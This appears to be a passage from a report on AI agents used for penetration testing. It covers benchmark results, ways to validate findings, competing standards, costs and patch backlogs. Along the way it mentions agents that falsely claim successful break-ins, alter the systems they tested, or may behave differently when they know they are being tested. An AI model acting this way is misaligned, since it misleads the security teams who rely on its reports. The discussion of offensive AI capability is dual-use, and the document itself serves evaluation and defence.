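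AI attackers succeed much less often when a network is actively defended. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested them on several simulated networks, where they succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases without defenders and in 0% to 55% when AI agents defended the networks. In one military scenario with 15 machines, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all of them.

In September, the US defence and technology contractor Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a network of its own that resembled a large company's (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). It tested them both with a stolen employee login and without one, and scored them from the network's own logs so that false claims of success earned no credit. All but one got into the network and four gained full control of it, but only Claude Mythos gained full control without a login. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had tested 30 models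 and counted three that could complete the whole attack. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, took full control in every attempt, with and without a login.

The September test also included a search for flaws in compiled programs, without access to their source code. Nearly all of the leading models found a flaw that Booz Allen had planted in a small program. Nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, though one of them analysed the faulty component correctly before judging it safe. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the flaw, and only Mythos 5 analysed it well enough to exploit it.

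The result rests on only one real, unplanted flaw, but it suggests that tests with planted flaws can greatly overstate coverage. The same caution applies to OpenAI's figure of 92% for Aardvark, which came partly or wholly from known and planted flaws. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the threat, since it announced the index together with a new product for defending against AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026).

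Scaffolds also affected these results. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software in the main test, and Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than entering the network. When Booz Allen gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack scaffold, the model performed almost as well as Mythos. The rankings cover models without scaffolds, so an organisation that buys a complete testing product could see quite different results.

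### Why reaching the goal is not coverage

An agent on a simulated network needs only one route to the goal. Suppose a company has 40 flaws and three routes to its payroll database, each using five flaws that the other routes don't. An agent that finds the same route every time scores 100% on a test of whether it can reach the database, but its coverage is 5 of the 40 flaws, or 12.5%. If the company repairs those five flaws, an attacker can still use either of the other routes.

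Another agent that finds 30 of the 40 flaws but never completes the last step of any route would score zero on the same test, although its coverage is 75% and its report would be far more useful for repairs. Counting completed steps, as AISI does, gives partial credit for progress along the intended route, but still none for flaws found elsewhere.

Simulated networks also differ from real ones in ways that affect how much an agent finds. The designer of a simulated network makes sure that a route exists, so it makes sense for an agent to keep trying. In a real company there may be nothing left to find, and the agent has to decide when to stop. False alarms also matter more in a company because they waste an engineer's time, and not usually just the agent's. Real networks also contain thousands of machines that don't help an attacker get any further.

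Tests on separate targets also don't measure how many flaws an agent misses. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that 19 models attacked 300 test servers without advance information about them, and the best success rate was 69.3%. A server that an agent broke into through one flaw could have several more.

Scores on such tests may not even predict which agent will do better on a live network. Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS and CyAgent, both using GPT-5, on Cybench, a collection of self-contained hacking challenges. ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of them and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, the same two agents scored 53.2 and 19.4 respectively. Planning and persistence matter much more when the agent has to choose among thousands of machines.

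Many public tests are also now too easy for the best models. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security testing company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He said the industry was "very far away" from measuring what a model can do in a real environment. Armadin has an interest in saying this because it sells such testing, but AISI had a similar problem when the newest models it tested completed nearly all of its longest tasks.

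*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct way to measure coverage. Evaluators would keep a list of the known flaws in each test system, match an agent's findings against it, and add any genuine flaws that the list was missing. They would also run each agent several times and count the different flaws it finds across all runs. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security testing company, but anyone could apply the method to a competitor's agent or to a human tester.

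## How can an automated assessment be validated before anyone relies on it?

Anyone who relies on a security report trusts that each listed flaw is real, that its severity is right, and that the assessor missed nothing serious. An engineer can confirm that a flaw is real by exploiting it once. Severity takes more work to check because it depends on what an attacker would need beforehand and what they would gain. Checking for serious missed flaws is hardest, because the organisation has to try the method on flaws it already knows about or search again in a different way.

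A report can correctly identify a vulnerability but overstate its severity. The *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (November 2026), from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, therefore counts false alarms and overstated severity separately. In Anthropic's scan of open-source software, a combined error rate would have hidden that most of the errors were in severity ratings.

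### Is each flaw real?

Four checks are common, and each catches different errors:

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attack in a safe copy | Invented flaws, misread code, exploits that never worked | Differences between the copy and the live system |
| Automatic proof | False claims of success | Flaws that have no simple proof |
| Second model | Contradictions, duplicates, findings outside the scope | Mistakes that both models make |
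| Human review | Deliberate design choices, defences recorded nowhere in the code | Technical details, when the reviewer is rushed |

Repeating the attack gives the strongest evidence. The agent writes down its steps, and an engineer follows them on a fresh copy of the system without the agent's help. The copy has to be fresh because the agent may have altered the one it worked on, as Cloudflare's agents sometimes did. The Cloud Security Alliance requires steps that a competent outsider could follow without access to the AI system. The steps should normally include a comparison, such as the response a secure page would give. Without one, an engineer might mistake normal behaviour for a break-in, as ARTEMIS did when it took a "200 OK" reply for a successful login.

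Even a careful copy can differ from the live system. A firewall might block the attack in production, or a production-only setting might expose something that the copy doesn't. Some attacks can't be repeated safely, or at all, because they destroy data or work only once. For these, the standard accepts a recording of the first success if equipment outside the agent's sole control captured it, and the report has to label the finding as based on a recording.

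Ordinary code can check some of an agent's claims. Before the test, an engineer puts a harmless marker, such as a file containing a random 32-character string, where only an administrator should be able to read it. An agent that claims to have read protected files must return the string, and a short program compares it with the original. This catches convincing but invented accounts of a break-in, because a model can't guess the string.

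The marker should exist only on the target. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a conference talk (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), gives the example of an agent that read the password file on its own machine because of a quoting mistake in a command. Most Unix machines have a similar file, so this can easily look like a successful attack, whereas a search for a random marker would have failed.

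Other flaws need different kinds of proof. If a flaw lets an attacker run commands on a server without seeing the results, the agent can make the server contact a listening machine that the tester controls. If a flaw shows one customer another customer's invoices, the tester can send the same request from two accounts and compare the responses. If every account gets the same page, the data may be public. The Cloud Security Alliance requires such paired observations for every finding of this kind.

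Finding a marker string proves only that the agent reached it. An agent that finds the string in an old backup has discovered a leak, but perhaps not the flaw it reported. Business-logic flaws are even harder to validate. A program can confirm that a customer kept loyalty points after cancelling an order, but someone has to know whether the shop allows that.

#### Why two models may share a mistake

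A second model can cheaply review findings that have no automatic proof, and ARTEMIS's triage module does some of this reviewing. But the two models may make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so both may repeat the same error about a programming language. Both usually receive the same files, so both can miss a firewall that an administrator configured elsewhere. The second model may also accept the first one's confident explanation without checking the code.

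Suppose an agent reports 100 findings, of which 50 are false. A second model accepts all the real ones and rejects 80% of the false ones:

- false alarms left = 20% of 50 = 10
- precision = 50 ÷ 60 = 83%

Now suppose that 25 of the false findings come from a misunderstanding that the second model shares. It accepts all 25 and rejects 80% of the others:

- false alarms left = 25 + 20% of 25 = 30
- precision = 50 ÷ 80 = about 63%

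Using a model from another developer, hiding the first model's explanation and supplying more information about the live system should each reduce shared mistakes. Even then, many false alarms can pass the review if real flaws are rare.

The Cloud Security Alliance counts a second model's agreement as confirmation only if that model gathers new evidence by interacting with the target, for instance by sending the request again and reading the response. Agreement based only on reading the first model's report doesn't count, even if the second model comes from a different developer. This seems right, because having more models read a mistaken report adds no evidence about the server.

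Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially on long lists. An organisation can measure this by adding a few known false findings to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer accepts.

### Is the severity right?

To check severity, an engineer repeats the attack under the conditions a real attacker would face, using the least powerful account the report claims is enough, starting where the attacker would start, and leaving the organisation's other defences on. In the Temporal case, where the model reported a critical flaw, this check would have shown that an ordinary account was not enough. The engineer then looks at what the attack obtained, since the same flaw may expose a lunch menu or patient records.

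The Cloud Security Alliance recommends separate evidence of impact for every finding rated high or critical. It also judges an attack chain as a whole, so five minor weaknesses would count as serious if together they exposed a payroll database.

Records of real attacks can help an organisation decide what to fix first. According to figures from Britain's NCSC reported by Digital Watch, more than 40,000 vulnerabilities were added to the international catalogue of published flaws in 2025. That year, a US government list of flaws that attackers had used grew by about 400, or one for every 100 new catalogue entries. About 40 of the 400 were unknown to defenders when attackers first used them. But these lists cover published flaws in widely used products, so they can't help a hospital judge a flaw in its own booking site.

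Reviewers who can see the model's rating may drift towards it, so an organisation can better judge how far to trust the model if two people each rate a sample without seeing the model's rating or each other's. If the two people often disagree, the organisation probably needs clearer rules for rating severity before it can attribute differences to the model's errors.

### Did the repair work?

To check a repair, the Cloud Security Alliance requires the tester to repeat the original steps and report whether the attack still works. Searching again and not finding the flaw isn't enough to show that the repair worked, because an agent's results vary from run to run and it could easily miss a flaw that is still there.

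Some attacks work only occasionally, for example when two requests arrive at almost the same moment. If an attack succeeded once in every five attempts before the repair, ten attempts afterwards would all fail about 11% of the time even if the flaw were still there (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). With 20 attempts, that chance drops to about 1%. The tester therefore needs to record the success rate before the repair to work out how many attempts to make afterwards.

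### Which systems did the agent test?

An agent can't find flaws in a system it never tested, so the search for missed flaws begins with a list of systems, which should not come from the agent alone. If a company has 200 web services and the agent discovers and tests 80 of them, it has tested everything on its own list but only 40% of the services on the company's list.

The Cloud Security Alliance ranks three sources for the list of systems. The weakest is the owner's inventory, because organisations forget about old servers. A list that an outside evaluator has directed or extended is better, and the best comes from a separate discovery tool that works differently from the agent. Anyone who wants to use the automated test in place of a human one needs at least the evaluator's list.

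An agent can also test a system and miss its flaws, for example by sending one request to a login page and moving on. The standard therefore covers how deeply the agent tested each area and which accounts it used.

### Planted flaws

A direct way to estimate coverage is to add known flaws to a copy of the system, run the assessment and count how many it finds. If it finds 15 of 20, the estimated coverage is 75%. Twenty is a small sample, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a common statistical method, gives a 95% range of about 53% to 89%. If the assessment found 75 of 100, the range would narrow to about 66% to 82%.

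These ranges account for chance, but not for the possibility that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, as was probably the case in Booz Allen's test. Engineers can make the test more realistic by reintroducing bugs that the organisation has fixed, or by recreating mistakes from past incidents. They should also include different kinds of flaw, because a good score on planted coding errors is not evidence that the agent can spot excessive permissions.

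The agent must not be able to look up the answers, for example in a project's change history, which might show when an engineer added each flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance requires evaluators to keep the list of planted flaws and the scoring system out of the agent's reach. It also requires them to compare runs that are openly tests with runs that look like ordinary work, in case the agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

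The copy should also contain safe code that looks suspicious, because an agent that flagged every line would find all 20 planted flaws but be useless. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* describes a test that measures both the share of real vulnerabilities a security tool identifies and the share of safe code it correctly passes.

Because planted flaws are exploitable, engineers should put them only in an isolated copy and delete it afterwards.

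### Repeated runs

An organisation can also estimate how many flaws were missed, without planting any, by comparing two searches. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one run finds 20 real flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second run found half of the first run's 20 flaws, so it probably finds about half of all the flaws. Its 15 would then be half of the total:

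- estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30
- found so far = 20 + 15 − 10 = 25
- estimated unseen = 30 − 25 = 5

The estimate is rough because these numbers are small. A 95% range for the total is 25 to about 36 flaws. As 25 have already been found, up to about 11 may remain undetected.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the runs are independent, meaning the second run is as likely to find a flaw the first missed as one the first found. Two runs of the same model are not independent, because they share knowledge, tools and tendencies. A flaw the model detects easily will probably turn up in both runs, and one it can't recognise will turn up in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

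For example, suppose the company has 60 flaws, but the model can find only 30 of them in any run. Two runs that find 20 and 15 of those 30 would have about 10 in common, so the estimate would again be 30 flaws in total and 5 unseen, when 35 would actually be unseen. The organisation should therefore treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

Using different models, or an agent and a person, makes the runs more independent. But if the two searches cover different places, the overlap may be too small and the estimate too high. Testers P1 and P4 in the university study appear to have found no flaws in common, so the calculation for them would divide by zero.

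Mistakes in matching the findings also distort the estimate. If a reviewer failed to match two of the 10 shared flaws because their descriptions differed, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 37.5. Reviewers should remove false alarms and merge duplicates before calculating the total.

A vendor could also run its agent ten times and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the Cloud Security Alliance requires vendors who base a claim on several runs to decide in advance how many runs to do and how to combine the results. Their evidence must include the result of each run and, for stronger claims, a measure of how much the runs differed, such as the share of all findings that two runs have in common. In the example above, that share is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

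### Parallel human tests

An organisation can also hire a human tester to examine the same systems without seeing the agent's report. If the tester finds 12 serious flaws and the agent found 6 of them, the agent's coverage of those 12 is 50%. The 6 flaws the agent missed are often more useful than the percentage, because they may show a pattern. For example, finding each of them might require looking at a screen, as with the TinyPilot flaw that ARTEMIS missed.

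The human test is an imperfect basis for comparison, because the best individuals in the university study found only about a quarter of the flaws the group found. Methods also vary, and *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) cites research indicating that penetration testing lacks a standard in some fields.

Some companies compare AI agents with a group of people instead. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* describes a benchmark for web applications in which a score of 100 means matching the company's associate penetration testers, so it doesn't show that an agent matches senior testers. The score combines how faithfully the agent reproduces human findings, how difficult those findings are, how many categories of flaw they cover and how consistent the agent is between runs.

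NetSPI combines these four parts with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance. An agent that scored 100 on three parts and 20 on the other would get 67 overall, compared with 80 from an ordinary average. The Cloud Security Alliance forbids combined scores, so that strength in one area can't offset weakness in another. Separate scores are more useful to a buyer with a particular concern, such as a bank that cares mainly about missed flaws, because it couldn't tell from a combined score of 67 whether the agent missed flaws or was inconsistent.

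### Auditing clean reports

A programme that assesses hundreds of organisations can measure how often a clean report is wrong, which a single organisation can't do. The organisers choose some of the clean reports at random and recheck those organisations more thoroughly. A report counts as wrong if the recheck finds a serious flaw that was in scope and present during the first assessment.

Suppose they recheck 60 and find none wrong. The true error rate may not be zero, but it is probably below 5%. If 5% of all clean reports were wrong, the chance of choosing 60 at random without meeting a wrong one would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or just under 5%. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of rechecks:

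- 60 rechecks, none wrong: 3 ÷ 60 = 5%
- 300 rechecks, none wrong: 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If one of the 60 turned out to be wrong, the upper limit would rise to about 8%. The organisers should then find out why that report was wrong, because other clean reports could be wrong for the same reason.

With a 5% limit, a programme that issued 2,000 clean reports could still have wrongly reassured up to 100 organisations. The limit applies only to the programme as a whole. If 20 of the 60 rechecks were at hospitals, the limit for hospitals would be about 15%.

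The result depends on how well the recheck finds wrong reports. If it would notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 10%. Running the same model again would be a particularly poor recheck, since it would probably miss the same flaws. The programme therefore needs experienced people to do the recheck, or at least a different method with better access. It should not tell the original assessors in advance which reports it will recheck.

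Random samples can also measure precision, the share of candidates that are real. Checking a random sample of 200 of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard that outside firms have not reviewed would estimate this share to within about seven percentage points. None of the three main programmes described earlier has published an audit of its clean reports.

### What current guidance recommends

Government guidance mostly sets out principles. According to Digital Watch, the NCSC's *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026), published in May, recommends verifying results through both AI and human review. It also warns that finding vulnerabilities can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for handling them. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, similarly advises organisations to filter out false alarms and have people experienced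 in security or the relevant systems validate the results.

Three industry documents go into more detail. Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* introduces a free blueprint for building an assessment system, with about 130 requirements. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) sets rules, in three increasingly strict tiers, for platforms that run tests by themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard covers how far someone can rely on the results.

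| | Cisco | OWASP | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming findings | A separate validating agent, with a person making the final decision | Evidence and human review from tier 2; independent reproduction recommended in tier 3 | Independent reproduction, with a narrow exception for unsafe attacks |
| Missed flaws | Minimum coverage, then continue until the search stops paying off | Disclosure of coverage from tier 1 and of the rate of missed flaws from tier 2 | Comparison with a list of systems that doesn't come only from the agent |
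| Who checks | The user | Anyone, including the vendor | An evaluator independent of the vendor, for stronger claims |

Cisco is unusual in defining when an assessment is finished. The agents must reach a minimum coverage set by the user, and further searching must no longer find enough to justify its cost. For example, a company might require its agents to examine 95% of its code and then continue until spending another £1,000 on tokens produces no confirmed flaw. This is a sensible way to control spending, but a model will also stop finding flaws once it has found all those it can recognise, even if others remain.

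Cisco's system checks every function against written rules while other agents explore more freely. When the exploring agents confirm a flaw that the rules missed, the system records the gap so that a new rule can be added for future assessments. It cannot record a flaw that both the rules and the exploring agents miss.

OWASP's standard requires vendors in its lowest tier to disclose their false-alarm rate and coverage, but doesn't require evidence-based validation of findings until the second tier. A buyer therefore needs to ask which tier a vendor has reached. OWASP's *APTS*, the project's page on GitHub, describes the standard as a set of governance rules, not a testing method. The standard has no certification body, and vendors may assess themselves. *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* (2026), published by the security company Astra Security, says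 that Astra helps to lead the project, so the rules come partly from a company that they would govern.

The Cloud Security Alliance has the strictest rules, but nobody can be certified under them until it publishes three supporting documents, including the guide for evaluators. All four people listed as authors or contributors work for Terra Security, which sells AI-based penetration testing. This is awkward because the standard has a rule against presenting a standard as neutral if a company in this market wrote or controls it. Its requirement for independent reproduction is still sound, and is more demanding than most vendors would choose for themselves.

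CREST has so far emphasised accountability more than measurement. Its research on AI in penetration testing, announced in March (Simpson, 2026), is based on evidence from accredited organisations. CREST reports that 47% of organisations use AI to help write reports and 44% use it for scanning, but only 9% use autonomous agents to carry out tests. It concludes that AI is adding to testers' expertise rather than replacing them, and that using AI without clear accountability creates risk. A blog post by the security company Security Arsenal describes a new CREST framework for AI-enabled testing and its first accreditations, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for the details.

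### Which checks suit which use?

#### A repair list

A repair list can be useful even if it is incomplete, so most of the effort should go into precision and severity:

1. Merge duplicates and remove anything outside the scope. A second model can do much of this.
2. Repeat the attack, or obtain automatic proof, for every finding rated high or critical.
3. Ask an engineer who knows the system to correct the severity ratings and look for minor flaws that form a chain.
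4. Check a random sample of the lower-rated findings. If many are real and underrated, check the rest.
5. After each repair, repeat the original attack.

A small company may not have anyone who can do the second step. It could make cheap fixes, such as changing a default password, without proof that the problem is real, and pay for outside help only where a fix would be expensive or disruptive.

#### A compliance certificate

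The organisation should first ask whether the body that requires the test will accept one run by AI. The payment-card industry's security standard, for example, requires a qualified tester who is organisationally independent of the systems under test. Certification under the Cloud Security Alliance's standard would not oblige any other body to accept the result. If the answer is yes, these checks come on top of those for a repair list:

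1. Compare the systems the agent tested with a list that doesn't depend on the agent.
2. Use at least two accounts with different permissions. Otherwise, the report should describe access control as untested.
3. Have someone independent of the vendor reproduce the findings.
4. State what the agent did not test, how many runs it made and which parts of a human test the result replaces.
5. Record the model, instructions and tools. Under the standard, a significant change to any of these invalidates the claim until an evaluator has checked the new version.

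A report with no findings needs the most explanation. The standard requires a written statement of which accounts and areas the agent tested, which areas it left out and what conditions limited the search.

#### An insurance decision

An insurer mainly wants to know how much a clean report should lower its estimate of the risk. Suppose that 30% of applicants have a serious flaw, and that the assessment would catch a serious flaw at 75% of those companies. Out of 1,000 applicants, 300 have a flaw, and 75 of them still get a clean report. So do the 700 without a flaw, assuming that reviewers have removed the false alarms:

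- chance of a serious flaw despite a clean report = 75 ÷ 775 = about 10%

If the assessment caught a flaw at only 40% of those companies, the chance would be 180 ÷ 880, or about 20%. The insurer therefore needs a measured detection rate, ideally from random audits of companies like its customers. Planted flaws can provide a first estimate, but they may be easier to find than real ones, so the insurer should use the lower end of the estimated range.

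An applicant also has a reason to make the result look good. It could leave its oldest server out of scope, or run the assessment five times and submit the cleanest report. To prevent this, the insurer can set the scope, choose the assessor and require the results of every run. It should also find out who pays if the report is wrong. When an AI-run test replaces a human one, the Cloud Security Alliance requires the claim to name the party accountable for its accuracy and explain what someone relying on the claim can do if the evidence proves seriously deficient.

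## How much computing, money and human labour does it take?

Judging by the published examples, the tokens an AI agent needs to search one organisation's code or network can cost between a few hundred and a few thousand pounds. People then have to check the findings and repair the flaws, which often costs more.

### What determines the computing bill

AI companies charge by the token, and an agent usually uses most of its tokens to read. Before choosing each step, the model rereads much of the job's history. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) followed four agents through 200 attempts to find flaws in open-source programs. The average attempt used about 3.9 million tokens. The agents used 43% of them to locate and understand the relevant code, and another 17% to work out what might be wrong and how to trigger it. A large codebase is therefore expensive mainly because the agent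 has more to read.

An assessor can save money by reading the riskiest code first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic had the model score every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, then assigned agents to individual files, starting with the highest scores. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so $20,000 is the more realistic price.

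Harder tasks also use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person one minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week of work needs billions, although individual tasks vary a lot. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

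Running agents in parallel saves time but not tokens. Fifty agents working for an hour cost about as much as one agent working for fifty hours, or more if each has to read the same background material. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that splitting a fixed budget between several short attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a command line. Attacking a live network is such a task, but the study did not make this comparison on its hacking tests.

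The choice of model can matter more than any of this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a run of 100 million tokens:

- Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85
- GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download: about $46
- DeepSeek V4-Pro, also downloadable: $1.19

On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. But DeepSeek made much less progress through The Last Ones, so its low price is most useful for easier flaws.

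Cost estimates for the most expensive models are easy to get wrong. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* gives Mythos Preview's list price as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. One published estimate put a 100-million-token attempt at $12,500, which assumes that the model writes every token. Providers charge less for text the model has already read, and the discount was 90% in the tests in *Antaeus* (2026), a paper on finding logic flaws. If all 100 million tokens qualified for that discount, the attempt would cost $250. The true cost is between these two figures, probably much nearer to $250.

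A poor scaffold can waste money. Lu and Chen gave three agents the same DeepSeek model and the same ten tasks, each of which required making a program crash. OpenCode succeeded at all ten for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. EnIGMA succeeded at five for $21.06 ($4.21 per success), and an agent from the Cybench project succeeded at five for $49.34 ($9.87 per success). Each agent tried each task only once, so the exact gaps may not hold, but the agent that spent the most was clearly not the best. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent simply cut off old history when it grew too long, and Lu and Chen suspect that this made them repeat work.

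### When more tokens stop helping

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same amount. All ten models it tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A single long run is therefore affordable, but a thorough assessment needs many of them, so the costs add up.

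On The Last Ones, two of five models had stopped improving by the time they had used 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be stuck on steps that were too hard for it, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps. On a real network, where nobody knows how many flaws there are, an organisation would have trouble telling these two situations apart.

The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the tests, suggests choosing a budget by cost per success: the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of hard tasks:

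- at $2 each, 5 succeed: $200 ÷ 5 = $40 per success
- at $10 each, 40 succeed: $1,000 ÷ 40 = $25 per success
- at $40 each, 60 succeed: $4,000 ÷ 60 = $67 per success

These numbers are invented, but AISI and Irregular saw the same fall and rise in cost per success in their tests. Very short attempts end before the agent makes useful progress, and very long ones keep spending money on agents that went wrong hours earlier. The budget with the lowest cost per success is not always the best one. A bank might pay $67 per success if the extra 20 flaws would let someone move money.

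A larger budget probably helps less in a real assessment than in the AISI test, because every task in the test had a solution and the agents received confirmation when they found it.

### What one organisation costs

The British hackathons are the best basis for a unit cost, because the Government Cyber Coordination Centre published both the bill and the number of findings:

- £13,000 ÷ 9 organisations = about £1,440 per organisation
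- £13,000 ÷ 407 findings = about £32 per finding

Neither figure includes the staff who built the scaffolds, attended the weekly sessions and checked the results. The token cost per organisation is similar to that of other exercises. AISI spent under £1,000 assessing its own cloud platform, and the two versions of ARTEMIS cost $291 and $944 to run.

The cost per finding varies far more, largely because "finding" can mean many things. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) measured $1.77 per warning for Claude Code and $2.93 for Codex, but a warning may be false. *Antaeus* cost about $27 for each real flaw it detected, compared with about $58 for a more conventional agent. Finding several dozen flaws in OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, or a few hundred dollars each. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with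 no guarantee that it will be serious. The hackathons' £32 is therefore the cost of mixed findings in code that had probably been scrutinised less than OpenBSD.

### An illustration with 10,000 organisations

Suppose a government wanted to assess 10,000 organisations. This calculation makes four assumptions:

- Tokens cost £1,440 per organisation, as in the hackathons.
- Each organisation has about 45 findings, also as in the hackathons.
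- A person spends one hour reviewing each finding. Curl's security team took several hours over five findings, so this is plausible for people who know the software.
- A reviewer works 1,700 hours a year and costs £50 an hour.

The tokens would cost about £14 million and produce about 450,000 findings. At 1,700 findings per person-year, reviewing them would take about 265 person-years and cost about £23 million. Under these assumptions, review costs more than tokens if a reviewer's time costs more than £32 an hour.

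Two changes make a large difference. Automatic filtering, for example by a second model, might remove 80% of the findings before anyone reads them. Private networks might also need much longer runs than public code, so the table includes a case where token costs are ten times higher and the number of findings stays the same.

| Scenario | Tokens | Review time | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
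| Hackathon rates | £14m | 265 person-years | £23m | £37m |
| Filter removes 80% of findings | £14m | 53 person-years | £4.5m | £19m |
| Tokens cost ten times as much | £144m | 265 person-years | £23m | £167m |
| Both changes | £144m | 53 person-years | £4.5m | £149m |

Filtering roughly halves the total cost at hackathon rates, but barely changes it if the runs are ten times as expensive. In that case, using a cheaper model would save much more than filtering. At AISI's prices, replacing Opus with GLM-5.2 would cut the token bill by almost half, though GLM-5.2 might find fewer flaws.

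Assuming that 80% of the findings can be removed is optimistic, because the hackathon teams had already filtered out some of the weaker ones before arriving at 407. Removing that many is safe only if most of the 407 are false, duplicated or trivial.

The number of findings per organisation is even less certain. The hackathons covered government bodies that write a lot of software, whereas a small charity might have only a website and some email accounts. But NodeZero reported about 250 vulnerabilities per defence contractor. At that rate, 10,000 organisations would have 2.5 million findings, which would take about 1,470 person-years to review.

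Spread evenly, 265 person-years is only about 45 hours per organisation. A government department could probably manage that, but many small firms have nobody who could do the work.

Repairs would take longer still. Even if filtering left only 90,000 flaws and each took one working day to fix, the repairs would need about 400 person-years. Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies and leads to about 400 repairs a month, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. At that pace, 90,000 repairs would take almost 19 years. These bodies might be able to make more than 400 repairs a month, since that figure also depends on how many flaws the service finds, but a programme of this size would still need many more people to make repairs.

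### Why repairs fall behind

In Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers have patched flaws more slowly than Anthropic has reported them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches.

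The number is low partly because of the early date and unannounced patches, but Anthropic also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked people.

Later counts of the repairs disagree. In November, VulnCheck reported that only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September, and called this "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) bases its main point on the same figure. The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. KIberblick pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched flaws on the same date. The dashboard's count is higher because it includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, even if the maintainer never replied to the report.

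The two records had already differed in September, when Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Maintainers therefore fixed either 15 or 208 more flaws in two months, depending on the record. The higher count is more believable because VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a vulnerability only when they have a patch.

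VulnCheck's comparison with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to maintainers, who had never heard about most of them. Counting only the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers gives:

- May: 97 patched of 1,596 reported = 6%
- November, by the ledger: 217 of 5,087 = 4%
- November, by the dashboard: 629 of 5,087 = 12%

The share of flaws patched doubled in less than six months, according to the dashboard. But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Delays in reporting also waste effort. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

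Anthropic is only one source of reports. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now receives about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the Linux project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), a developer of the Gentoo version of Linux, describes the work of handling reports. Someone has to decide how important each report is and check whether the suggested fix works without breaking something else. When an overworked volunteer gives up, the projects that depend on their software have to take on the work.

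Organisations that control their own code can fix vulnerabilities faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to companies, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly without help from volunteers. Careful checking also helps in open source. A small project run by KIberblick reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, with proof that each was real, and KIberblick says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This may be partly because 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,087.

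### Operation Patchlight

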